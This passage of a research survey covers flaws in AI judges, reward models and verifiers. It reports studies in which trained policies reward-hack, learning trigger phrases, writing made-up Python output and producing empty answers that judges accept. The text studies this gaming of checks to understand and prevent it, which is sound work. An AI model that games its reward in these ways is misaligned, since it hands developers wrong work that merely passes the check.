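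A written reference gives a judge something besides the image to check answers against. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference reduced its bias but also lowered its overall accuracy, because it rejected true details that its answer had left out. Zou and colleagues therefore have the judge correct both candidate answers against the image, then merge the corrected versions into a reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% overall, and from 26.3% to 45.3% where the less informative answer was better. The method took about twice as long for one judge whose running time they measured. The judge's preference for detail can also affect the corrections, so some false claims remain in the reference.

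### Failure to see and failure to use what was seen

A judge may accept a false statement about an image because it cannot see the relevant detail or because it gives that detail too little weight. To separate these causes, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, paired correct answers with versions that kept the reasoning plausible but misreported details such as the colour, number or position of objects. When a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they checked whether it could answer the visual question directly.

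| Judge | Ranked correctly | Misranked, and wrong when asked directly | Misranked, but right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after further training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of the first two judges' errors were on images that they had described correctly when asked. Some of those descriptions may have been guesses. If every question had four plausible answers and Qwen guessed whenever it could not see the detail, about 5 of its 16.4 points would come from guessing. With only two plausible answers, 14 would, which would leave little evidence of a weighting problem. A correct direct answer also shows only that the judge can see the detail when a question draws attention to it. While judging, it may perceive the image differently because it has just read a false description.

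The further training rewarded the judge for ranking three answers in the right order: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both the visual details and the reasoning. It cut errors by 46% on images the judge had described correctly and by 29% on the rest, so it seems to have improved the judge's use of visual information more than its perception. However, the test pairs contained the same general kind of edit as the training data, so some of the improvement may come from the judge learning to recognise edited answers.

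In both studies, a model can report information that its verdict does not reflect. Similarly, probes detected information about human preferences in the activations of text judges.

### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

A more controlled test keeps the answer the same and changes only the text around it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues gave 14 judges an image, a question and one candidate answer, with or without a supporting explanation. The 180 questions were about medical images, charts, and images that often lead models to invent details. The candidate answer was correct for 84 questions and incorrect for 96. The judges rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the lower two ratings as rejections.

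| Explanation | Incorrect answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations made the judges reject fewer wrong answers, and the effect was as large as that of deliberate persuasion. They also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy could miss the drop in rejections.

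Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to analyse it. The theory treats each answer as producing some level of apparent correctness, which is higher on average for correct answers but varies around that average. The judge accepts an answer if this level exceeds a threshold. Acceptance can therefore rise because the threshold falls, even if the judge is as good as before at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The two quantities are

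discrimination: d′ = z(share of incorrect answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

threshold: c = ½ × [z(share of incorrect answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily.

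Using the average rates in the table, z without explanations is −0.19 for the incorrect answers and −0.73 for the correct ones, giving d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With ordinary justifications, the values are −0.53 and −1.15, giving d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84. The threshold (c) falls substantially, while discrimination (d′) changes little. When the researchers calculated the changes separately for each judge, the average threshold fell by between 0.39 and 0.45. Average discrimination rose by between 0.04 and 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero.

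The theory gives no way to distinguish a judge that becomes more lenient from one for which explanations make all answers seem more correct by the same amount. In the second case, the explanation acts like the added term in the formula for directional bias. The terms cancel if both answers in a comparison have equally convincing explanations, but not if only one answer has an explanation or if a developer uses the judge to accept or reject answers individually. The main experiment tested only individual answers.

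The explanation had to support the answer in question to produce the effect. Adding generic text with no relevant content made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, and adding an explanation taken from another question made them much less likely to.

The effect also varied between judges. The open-weight judges' rejection rate for incorrect answers fell by about 20 points when the answers came with an explanation. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. However, explanations lowered Luna's rejection rate on a separate set of questions about objects in images.

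A further 70 questions were easy enough for the judges to answer correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. They rejected 84% of incorrect answers to these questions without explanations, but 77% with persuasive explanations. An inability to see the image probably did not cause this drop, and lucky guessing matters less here than in the study by Park and colleagues. The judges also still used the image when an explanation was present, since replacing the image with a blank one made them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

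On average, prompting judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection rate for incorrect answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations alone, and prompting them to answer the question first raised it by 13%. The benefit depended on the judge. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Training a policy on answers written without the image

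A policy can also neglect the image. Asked the colour of the bear in a picture of a polar bear, it may say brown because most bears are brown. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to construct preference pairs for training. They took questions and preferred answers from RLAIF-V, a dataset built from the feedback of open-source models. They had the policy answer each question with the image masked, which produced answers based on the text and general knowledge. When they masked the text instead, the answers were full of irrelevant visual detail. They used both kinds as the rejected answers in the new pairs.

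Some of these labels are wrong, because an answer written without the image can still be good. If the image shows a brown bear, for instance, "brown" is correct. The DPO loss, like the loss that ERL-VLM replaced for robot ratings, lets a few wrong labels have a large effect. The researchers therefore replaced it for the new pairs with

loss = [1 − σ(m)^q] / q

where m is the margin inside σ in the DPO loss, and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(m). At q = 1, it becomes 1 − σ(m), a form of the mean absolute error that ERL-VLM used. In effect, the new loss multiplies DPO's pressure on each pair by σ(m)^q. With q = 0.5, a pair that the policy strongly disputes, with σ(m) = 0.1, exerts about a third of its usual pressure. A pair with σ(m) = 0.9 keeps 95%.

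During training, q rises when the policy's average margin on a batch of pairs is small, which makes the loss more tolerant of errors. Zhang and colleagues based this rule on 100 examples they checked by hand, in which wrong labels generally came with smaller margins. But a small or negative margin can also mean that the policy strongly prefers the biased answer. In that case the label is correct and especially useful, but the new loss gives it less influence.

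The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using two scores from VLind-Bench, a test of how much models rely on language patterns and common-sense assumptions. They also measured how often the policy's answers mentioned objects not in the image.

| Training of the 7B policy | Common-sense score | Language score | Answers with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
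| DPO on the original pairs | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| DPO loss on the original and biased pairs | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0% |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7% |

Higher scores are better in the first two columns. The biased pairs helped even with the DPO loss, but most of the additional gain came from the new loss and a separate rule that gives more weight to kinds of pair with larger margins. The full method trained on more pairs than DPO did originally, but a version with the same total number scored 51.3 and 40.9, so extra data cannot explain the whole improvement. Gains were smaller for a policy with 13 billion parameters, which scored 42.1 and 25.1 compared with 37.1 and 21.2 for DPO. When the only added answers were those written without the image, the new loss raised the language score from 29.9 to 36.4 but lowered the common-sense score from 44.7 to 40.4.

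### Reward models for generated images

Reward models used to train image generators may have the opposite bias, giving more weight to an image's appearance than to whether it matches the prompt. This comes partly from how people labelled the training data. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a preference dataset whose annotators were told to put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt. A reward model trained on those labels would be reproducing the intended priority, even if a developer later used it to train a generator that is supposed to follow prompts. Another reward model, the LAION Aesthetic predictor, does not use the prompt at all.

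Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Training on HPS, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer, raised that reward and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered two measures of whether the image matched the prompt. The images had vivid, over-saturated colours and distorted objects. Training on an object detector's score instead produced simpler scenes that matched the prompt better but looked less appealing.

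Whether prompt matching declined depends on the measure. A third measure showed no consistent trend, and on a separate benchmark, the generator trained on HPS scored higher for both consistency with the prompt (0.30, up from 0.24) and, despite the distortions, realism (0.45, up from 0.36).

Hong and colleagues found these distortions, such as duplicated limbs or impossibly bent tennis rackets, with every reward they tried, so they tested reward models on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible defects. HPS chose the clean image 53% of the time, which is about chance. The aesthetic score chose it only 42% of the time, which suggests that it slightly favored something more common in the defective images. The researchers then prompted a vision-language model to detect defects, using about 200 example images to refine the prompt. It chose the clean image 80% of the time. Adding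 its score to HPS during training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, while consistency with the prompt hardly changed.

Faces provide clearer evidence that a preference for appearance can override a prompt. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 face images to vary 40 attributes one at a time. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score (0.49 to 0.68). Generators guided by such preferences produced younger and more feminine faces, and could make a face attractive even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

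People share this bias, so the reward models probably learned it from their labels. In a study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants tended to rank the real photographs they considered more attractive as better images. The effect was smaller when participants were told to judge image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

Developers can reward prompt matching separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a human-preference reward with one score for including what the prompt requested and another that penalises unwanted additions. It also penalises known ways of exploiting the rewards. When Hong and colleagues combined only HPS and the object detector, the scores were more stable than with either alone, but the images were still over-saturated and contained distorted objects.

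## Judge errors that a policy learns to trigger

A judge's error rate depends on which outputs it scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new outputs at every step, so the error rate can change during training even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge's only error is to accept wrong answers that open with a certain phrase, and 2% of the policy's wrong answers open that way. A developer who tests the judge before training will find that it accepts 2% of wrong answers. If training then spreads the phrase to every answer, the judge will accept every wrong answer.

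The accuracy of real judges varies widely with the outputs they judge. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. GPT-4o correctly judged 93.2% of ordinary answers, but only 72.6% of a harder set on which other models had disagreed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a larger difference in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such errors. In the study they cite, *Variation in Verification*, a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. That study did not train a policy, and Gupta and Joshi note that direct measurements during reinforcement learning are still missing.

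### False positives, false negatives and J

Most of this research concerns maths and programming, where answers are right or wrong. A verifier, which can be a program or a model, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Its errors have two rates, which combine into a single number called J, or Youden's index:

false-positive rate = P(verifier accepts | answer is wrong)

false-negative rate = P(verifier rejects | answer is right)

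J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each problem and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

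When a verifier's errors are random, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer gets an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer gets an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. J is the difference between these averages. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, so right answers keep 70% of the advantage they would have under a perfect verifier. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average than right ones.

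Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this does to training in an idealised model of GRPO. If w is the share of wrong answers to a problem, then

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For any positive J, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only makes this take longer. For a negative J, they take over. When the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the formula predicts.

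A policy can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J, because σ depends on which error is more common. Suppose 95% of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong and J is 0.3. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones, right answers have an average advantage 0.94 higher than wrong ones. If it instead accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the gap is 0.62. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do on problems that the policy rarely solves. This may explain why Gupta and Joshi report that, in the Python experiments with a J of 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. With clean rewards it scored 20.8, which still left most problems unsolved.

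### Inserting errors into a correct checker

The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but a policy can change them if the errors depend on something it controls. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic and test their effects using decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could insert errors into the reward and still measure the policy's true accuracy.

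They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 further problems. Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%, with answers sampled as in training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
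| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

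Random errors mostly delayed learning. Qwen had nearly caught up by the end of training, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also did little harm here, because the policy could avoid them without giving wrong answers. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common equation format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. If the verifier rejects every answer to some type of question, however, the policy cannot avoid the false negatives by changing how it answers, and it gets no reward to learn from.

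Systematic false positives did much more damage. The verifier that accepted near misses had a false-positive rate of nearly 100% after about 50 steps. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped rising.

The word "Certainly" led to a plateau in the same way. The policy opened its answers with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but had no further incentive to become more accurate. It could still solve most of the problems. Given sixteen attempts at each, Qwen found the right answer at least once on 90.0%, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

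With "python" as the trigger, the reward taught the policy a different way of answering, rather than just to add the word to its usual reasoning. The policy learned to write Python code, which was never run, and then make up the output. In one published example, it gives −33.054 where the answer is 79.637. Qwen solved only 4.0% of problems, even with sixteen attempts.

### When a trigger causes a plateau and when it causes collapse

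Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

The true advantage is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. Suppose two of four answers are right, so each right answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If the trigger appears in exactly the two right answers, C is +1. If it appears in exactly the two wrong answers, C is −1. If it appears in one of each, C is 0.

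To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers used phrases of three tokens as triggers. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers and trained a separate model for each one. There were about 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
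|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that appeared with right answers tended to cause a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common. For example, the policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers usually disappeared, and training continued normally.

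Rad and colleagues' model may explain why initial frequency matters. In their model, when several kinds of right answer all earn the reward, the kind most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A wrong answer with the trigger earns the same reward as a right answer without it, so the two may compete in a similar way, with a rare trigger starting far behind. This extends their result to a case they did not analyse.

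The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" produced a false positive 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, wrong answers with the trigger earned the reward only half the time, while right answers always earned it, and the policy learned almost normally without exploiting the trigger. A judge whose verdicts on the same answer vary may therefore be harder to exploit than an equally biased judge whose verdicts are perfectly consistent.

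### Why the starting error rate does not predict the outcome

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" appeared in about the same share of answers before training, so the verifiers that accepted them would have looked almost equally reliable in an initial test. But after training, one policy had a reward of 0.68 and the other had 0.02.

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and narrowed it to accept only those above or only those below. The narrower rule accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. In the terms used for preference labels, narrowing the rule turned an error with no overall direction into a directional bias.

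The outcome also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training. The false-positive rate stayed at zero, and the policy learned as if the verifier were correct. But the same model did worse than the base models under several versions of the near-miss rule, and its accuracy fell instead of levelling off. It could already produce nearly right answers, so the researchers think rewarding them did little to encourage improvement.

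Some systematic errors are hard for any policy to exploit. When a verifier accepted every answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Wide ranges did more harm, as did ranges around 300, the average length that answers reached under clean training.

Using the correct checker for one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took a correct reward on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

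The main results held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, they all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed. A real judge can have many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which outputs will trigger them.

### Experiments in which noise looks harmless

Other studies seem to show that a policy can tolerate a very unreliable verifier. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures from this study, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%.

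With 40% of rewards flipped, J is small but positive (0.2), so the formula predicts slow learning in the right direction. At 50%, J is zero, and the policy failed to learn, as predicted. The theory does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, when J was still 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both error rates on programming tasks. The highest average reward on the unit tests was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%, where J is zero. The result at 50% does not prove that the policy learned from worthless rewards, because each figure is the peak over a whole run, which may come early, and the training also kept a penalty for bad formatting that gave the policy something else to learn. Nearly all the combinations of error rates were run only once.

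The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that flipping the rewards of every answer in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that when all the answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Flipping only one creates a spurious difference, and training pushes the policy away from a right answer.

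The study also used real judges as verifiers. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model. If those runs are comparable with the others, the smaller judge lowered the best reward more than any level of random error in the grid.

By contrast, Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that noise does lasting harm. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that a model had written. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. The second figure understates the effect of entirely wrong references, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

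### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi argue that these findings mostly agree once we account for the kind of error. Random errors slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions, such as the wrong references in Zhu and Kang, give the policy no general trick to learn, so they either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

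Noise that seems only to slow learning can cause a permanent loss of accuracy. Suppose training uses the KL penalty described in the first section, with β = 0.1, and the policy starts out right 20% of the time. The best policy under that objective multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). A perfect verifier raises accuracy above 99.9%, but a noisy one with J = 0.2 raises it only to 65%. More training would not close this gap, because the noise changes the optimum. Gupta and Joshi cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Part of that loss arose because the study also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

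Some of the apparent tolerance for noise may also come from the choice of model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), another study in the review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Lv and colleagues tested a related Qwen model on the same benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

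The review also reports that policies trained with real language-model judges, without deliberately inserted triggers, have converged on empty or contentless outputs that the judges accepted. Another study in the review inserted eight biases into judges that score answers against a rubric. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

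### Faulty tests that did not damage the policy

A policy does not necessarily learn to exploit a false positive, even one that recurs every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the review's clearest example. It used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. A later project added about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of each model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones.

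For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On problems outside the training set, scored with the extra tests, the two copies of the model differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), so the inflated reward came with no clear gain or loss in the policy's ability.

The false positives were common on problems with weak tests, where 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. But the share across the whole training set stayed at about 15% throughout training. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so the policy had not learned a common trigger.

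GRPO compares programs within a group, which helps to explain this. If a wrong program and a right one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. But if every accepted program in a group is a false positive, training reinforces only wrong programs. Such groups made up 12% to 14% of those with at least one accepted program, and their share did not grow during training.

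The experiment cannot rule out a modest loss. Both copies improved by only about 2 points on the new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points, Zhang's upper bound, would be about a third of the gain. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen model using written rules that a human reviewer had approved, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong programs. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, which also provided the final scores. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find exploits that these did not.

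### How accurate a judge has to be

Gupta and Joshi report that in the training runs in *VerifyBench*, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These thresholds are the scores of Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%) on Yan and colleagues' benchmark.

If the thresholds do refer to those scores, they are hard to explain by random error. Half of the answers in the benchmark are right, so J equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The weaker judge then has a J of 0.62, three times the J in the experiment where the policy improved greatly despite 40% of rewards being flipped. The judge's errors were probably either more frequent on the policy's own answers or easier to exploit. On the harder set of answers, the same judge was right only 51.5% of the time.

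The thresholds don't establish what happens between 81% and 92%, and they may not apply to other tasks or policies. Higher accuracy can also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model that classifies answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker. Replacing that checker with xVerify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Another way to make the reward more reliable is to combine several judges, but the review warns that nine frontier judges carry only about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges, released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item and calculated

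effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If errors are independent, φ is 0 and nine judges provide nine votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which gives 2.18. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

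Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But Kohli found a similar 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is fixed in advance. The panel scored 92.7% there, and its best member scored 95.5%. Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. On the sentence task, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge per developer had only 1.93 effective votes.

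When judges' errors are correlated, a policy that learns to trigger errors in one judge during training could also trigger them in most of the panel. Kohli measured errors on fixed items, though, and did not look for triggers or train a policy.

### From accepting answers to comparing them

The result for random errors carries over to pairwise preferences almost unchanged. If both error rates equal e, then J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference. The feature f in the formula for directional bias can also play the role of a trigger. Conditional advantage would then measure whether outputs with more of that feature tend to be better or worse. But Egashira and colleagues tested only accept-or-reject rewards, and Gupta and Joshi largely exclude preference models from their review, so the rest of the comparison is inference.

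False negatives are likely to do more harm in pairwise comparisons than when a verifier scores answers one at a time, because every error in a pairwise label rewards the worse output. A verifier that rejects all English answers still gives no reward to a wrong answer in Chinese. But a judge that has to choose between a right answer in English and a wrong one in Chinese will choose the wrong one if its bias against English is strong enough.

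Plateaus may be less of a problem when a judge compares two answers than when a verifier scores each one separately. Once every answer contains "Certainly", a verifier that accepts the word gives them all the same reward, but a judge can choose the better answer again because the bonus for the word cancels out. The bonus cancels only if both answers have the same amount of the feature. One answer is almost always longer than the other, so a judge biased towards length could keep rewarding longer answers indefinitely. That would fit the growth in length and formatting under DPO, though those experiments did not measure conditional advantage.

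The risk also depends on whether the judge scores the policy's new outputs. With one fixed set of labels, DPO can strengthen only the preferences already in those labels. A policy that trains in rounds, or against a reward model, can produce outputs that were not in the original test of the judge. The preference-based evidence that Gupta and Joshi cite does not settle how often this happens, because it comes from robot experiments by Li and colleagues in which a script reversed the labels and the errors did not consistently favour any particular feature.

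The arithmetic task would allow a direct test. A program could compare two answers correctly but add a fixed bonus to any that contains "python" or "Certainly", and the policy could train on its verdicts for several rounds. If the reasoning above is right, "Certainly" should reduce accuracy much less than it did with an accept-or-reject reward. "Python" could still cause collapse, because answers with invented output would score higher than correct reasoning until nearly all the answers contained code.

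## Correcting biased AI labels with a small set of human labels

A developer who has only a judge's verdicts cannot tell how biased they are. Human labels for some of the same pairs can show how the judge's verdicts differ from people's, and a small number may be enough for this. Xia and colleagues used this idea in a training method called debiased DPO, in which the judge labels a large set of pairs, and both the judge and people label a small set.

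### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Debiased DPO changes only the loss, which it calculates in four steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary DPO loss on the large set, using the judge's labels.
2. For each pair in the small set, calculate the loss with the judge's label and again with the human label, and take the difference.
3. Multiply each difference by a weight w and average the results.
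4. Subtract this average from the loss in step 1.

The weight matters when the answers in the two sets come from different sources, for example when the human labels come from an older public dataset. For a pair of answers A and B,

w = [P_large(A) / P_small(A)] × [P_large(B) / P_small(B)]

where P_large and P_small are the probabilities that each set's source would write the answer. A pair that is three times as likely under the large set's source counts three times. If one model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

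The first section's example shows the effect. People pick the longer, worse answer 38% of the time, and the judge picks it 57% of the time. Suppose the large set has 10,000 such pairs and the small set has 500, and the judge happens to pick the longer answer in 56% of the small set. All weights are 1. The table gives the loss for two possible policies, one whose implied reward favours the longer answer by 0.3 and one whose implied reward favours the shorter answer by 0.45.

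| Quantity | Policy favouring the longer answer | Policy favouring the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the large set, AI labels | 0.683 | 0.750 |
| Loss on the small set, AI labels | 0.686 | 0.745 |
| Loss on the small set, human labels | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| Difference (AI minus human) | −0.054 | +0.081 |
| Corrected loss | 0.737 | 0.669 |

Training lowers the loss, so it would favour the first policy if it used the AI labels alone, but it favours the second under the corrected loss. The best policy under the corrected loss fits a win rate of 57 − (56 − 38) = 39% for the longer answer, close to the human figure. At β = 0.1, training then divides that answer's relative odds by about 88.

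Pairs on which the judge and the human agree add nothing to the correction. Where they disagree, the difference in loss is proportional to the policy's margin, which has no upper limit. A very flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by favouring the human's choice more and more strongly on those few pairs. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proven guarantee by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity.

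### Why mixing the labels leaves the bias in place

If a developer added the 500 human labels to the 10,000 AI labels and trained on all of them, the longer answer would win 56.1% of the comparisons instead of 57%, and training at β = 0.1 would still multiply its relative odds by nearly 12. More than 37% of the labels would have to be human before the shorter answer won a majority, and even then its reward advantage would be smaller than the human labels alone would give.

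Mixing human and AI labels fails because the policy fits the average of the two, and each additional AI label pulls that average towards the judge's preference. Debiased DPO subtracts the judge's bias however many AI labels there are, so adding more makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards the judge's preference.

The precision of the correction depends mainly on the small set. Let p be the probability that people pick the longer answer, d the share of pairs on which judge and human disagree, g the net difference between their win rates, and n the number of human labels. If the large set is big enough for its own sampling error to be negligible, then

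variance of the estimate from human labels alone = p(1 − p) / n

variance of the corrected estimate = (d − g²) / n

In the example, p is 0.38 and g is 0.18, so the AI labels help only if the judge and the human disagree on fewer than 27% of the pairs. Above that, the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone, even though debiasing removes the judge's average error.

### Flipped labels and real judges

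Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts, and answering single questions in a dialogue. For the main experiments, they took a dataset with trusted labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the trusted labels on a random 20% of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on the full set of trusted labels.

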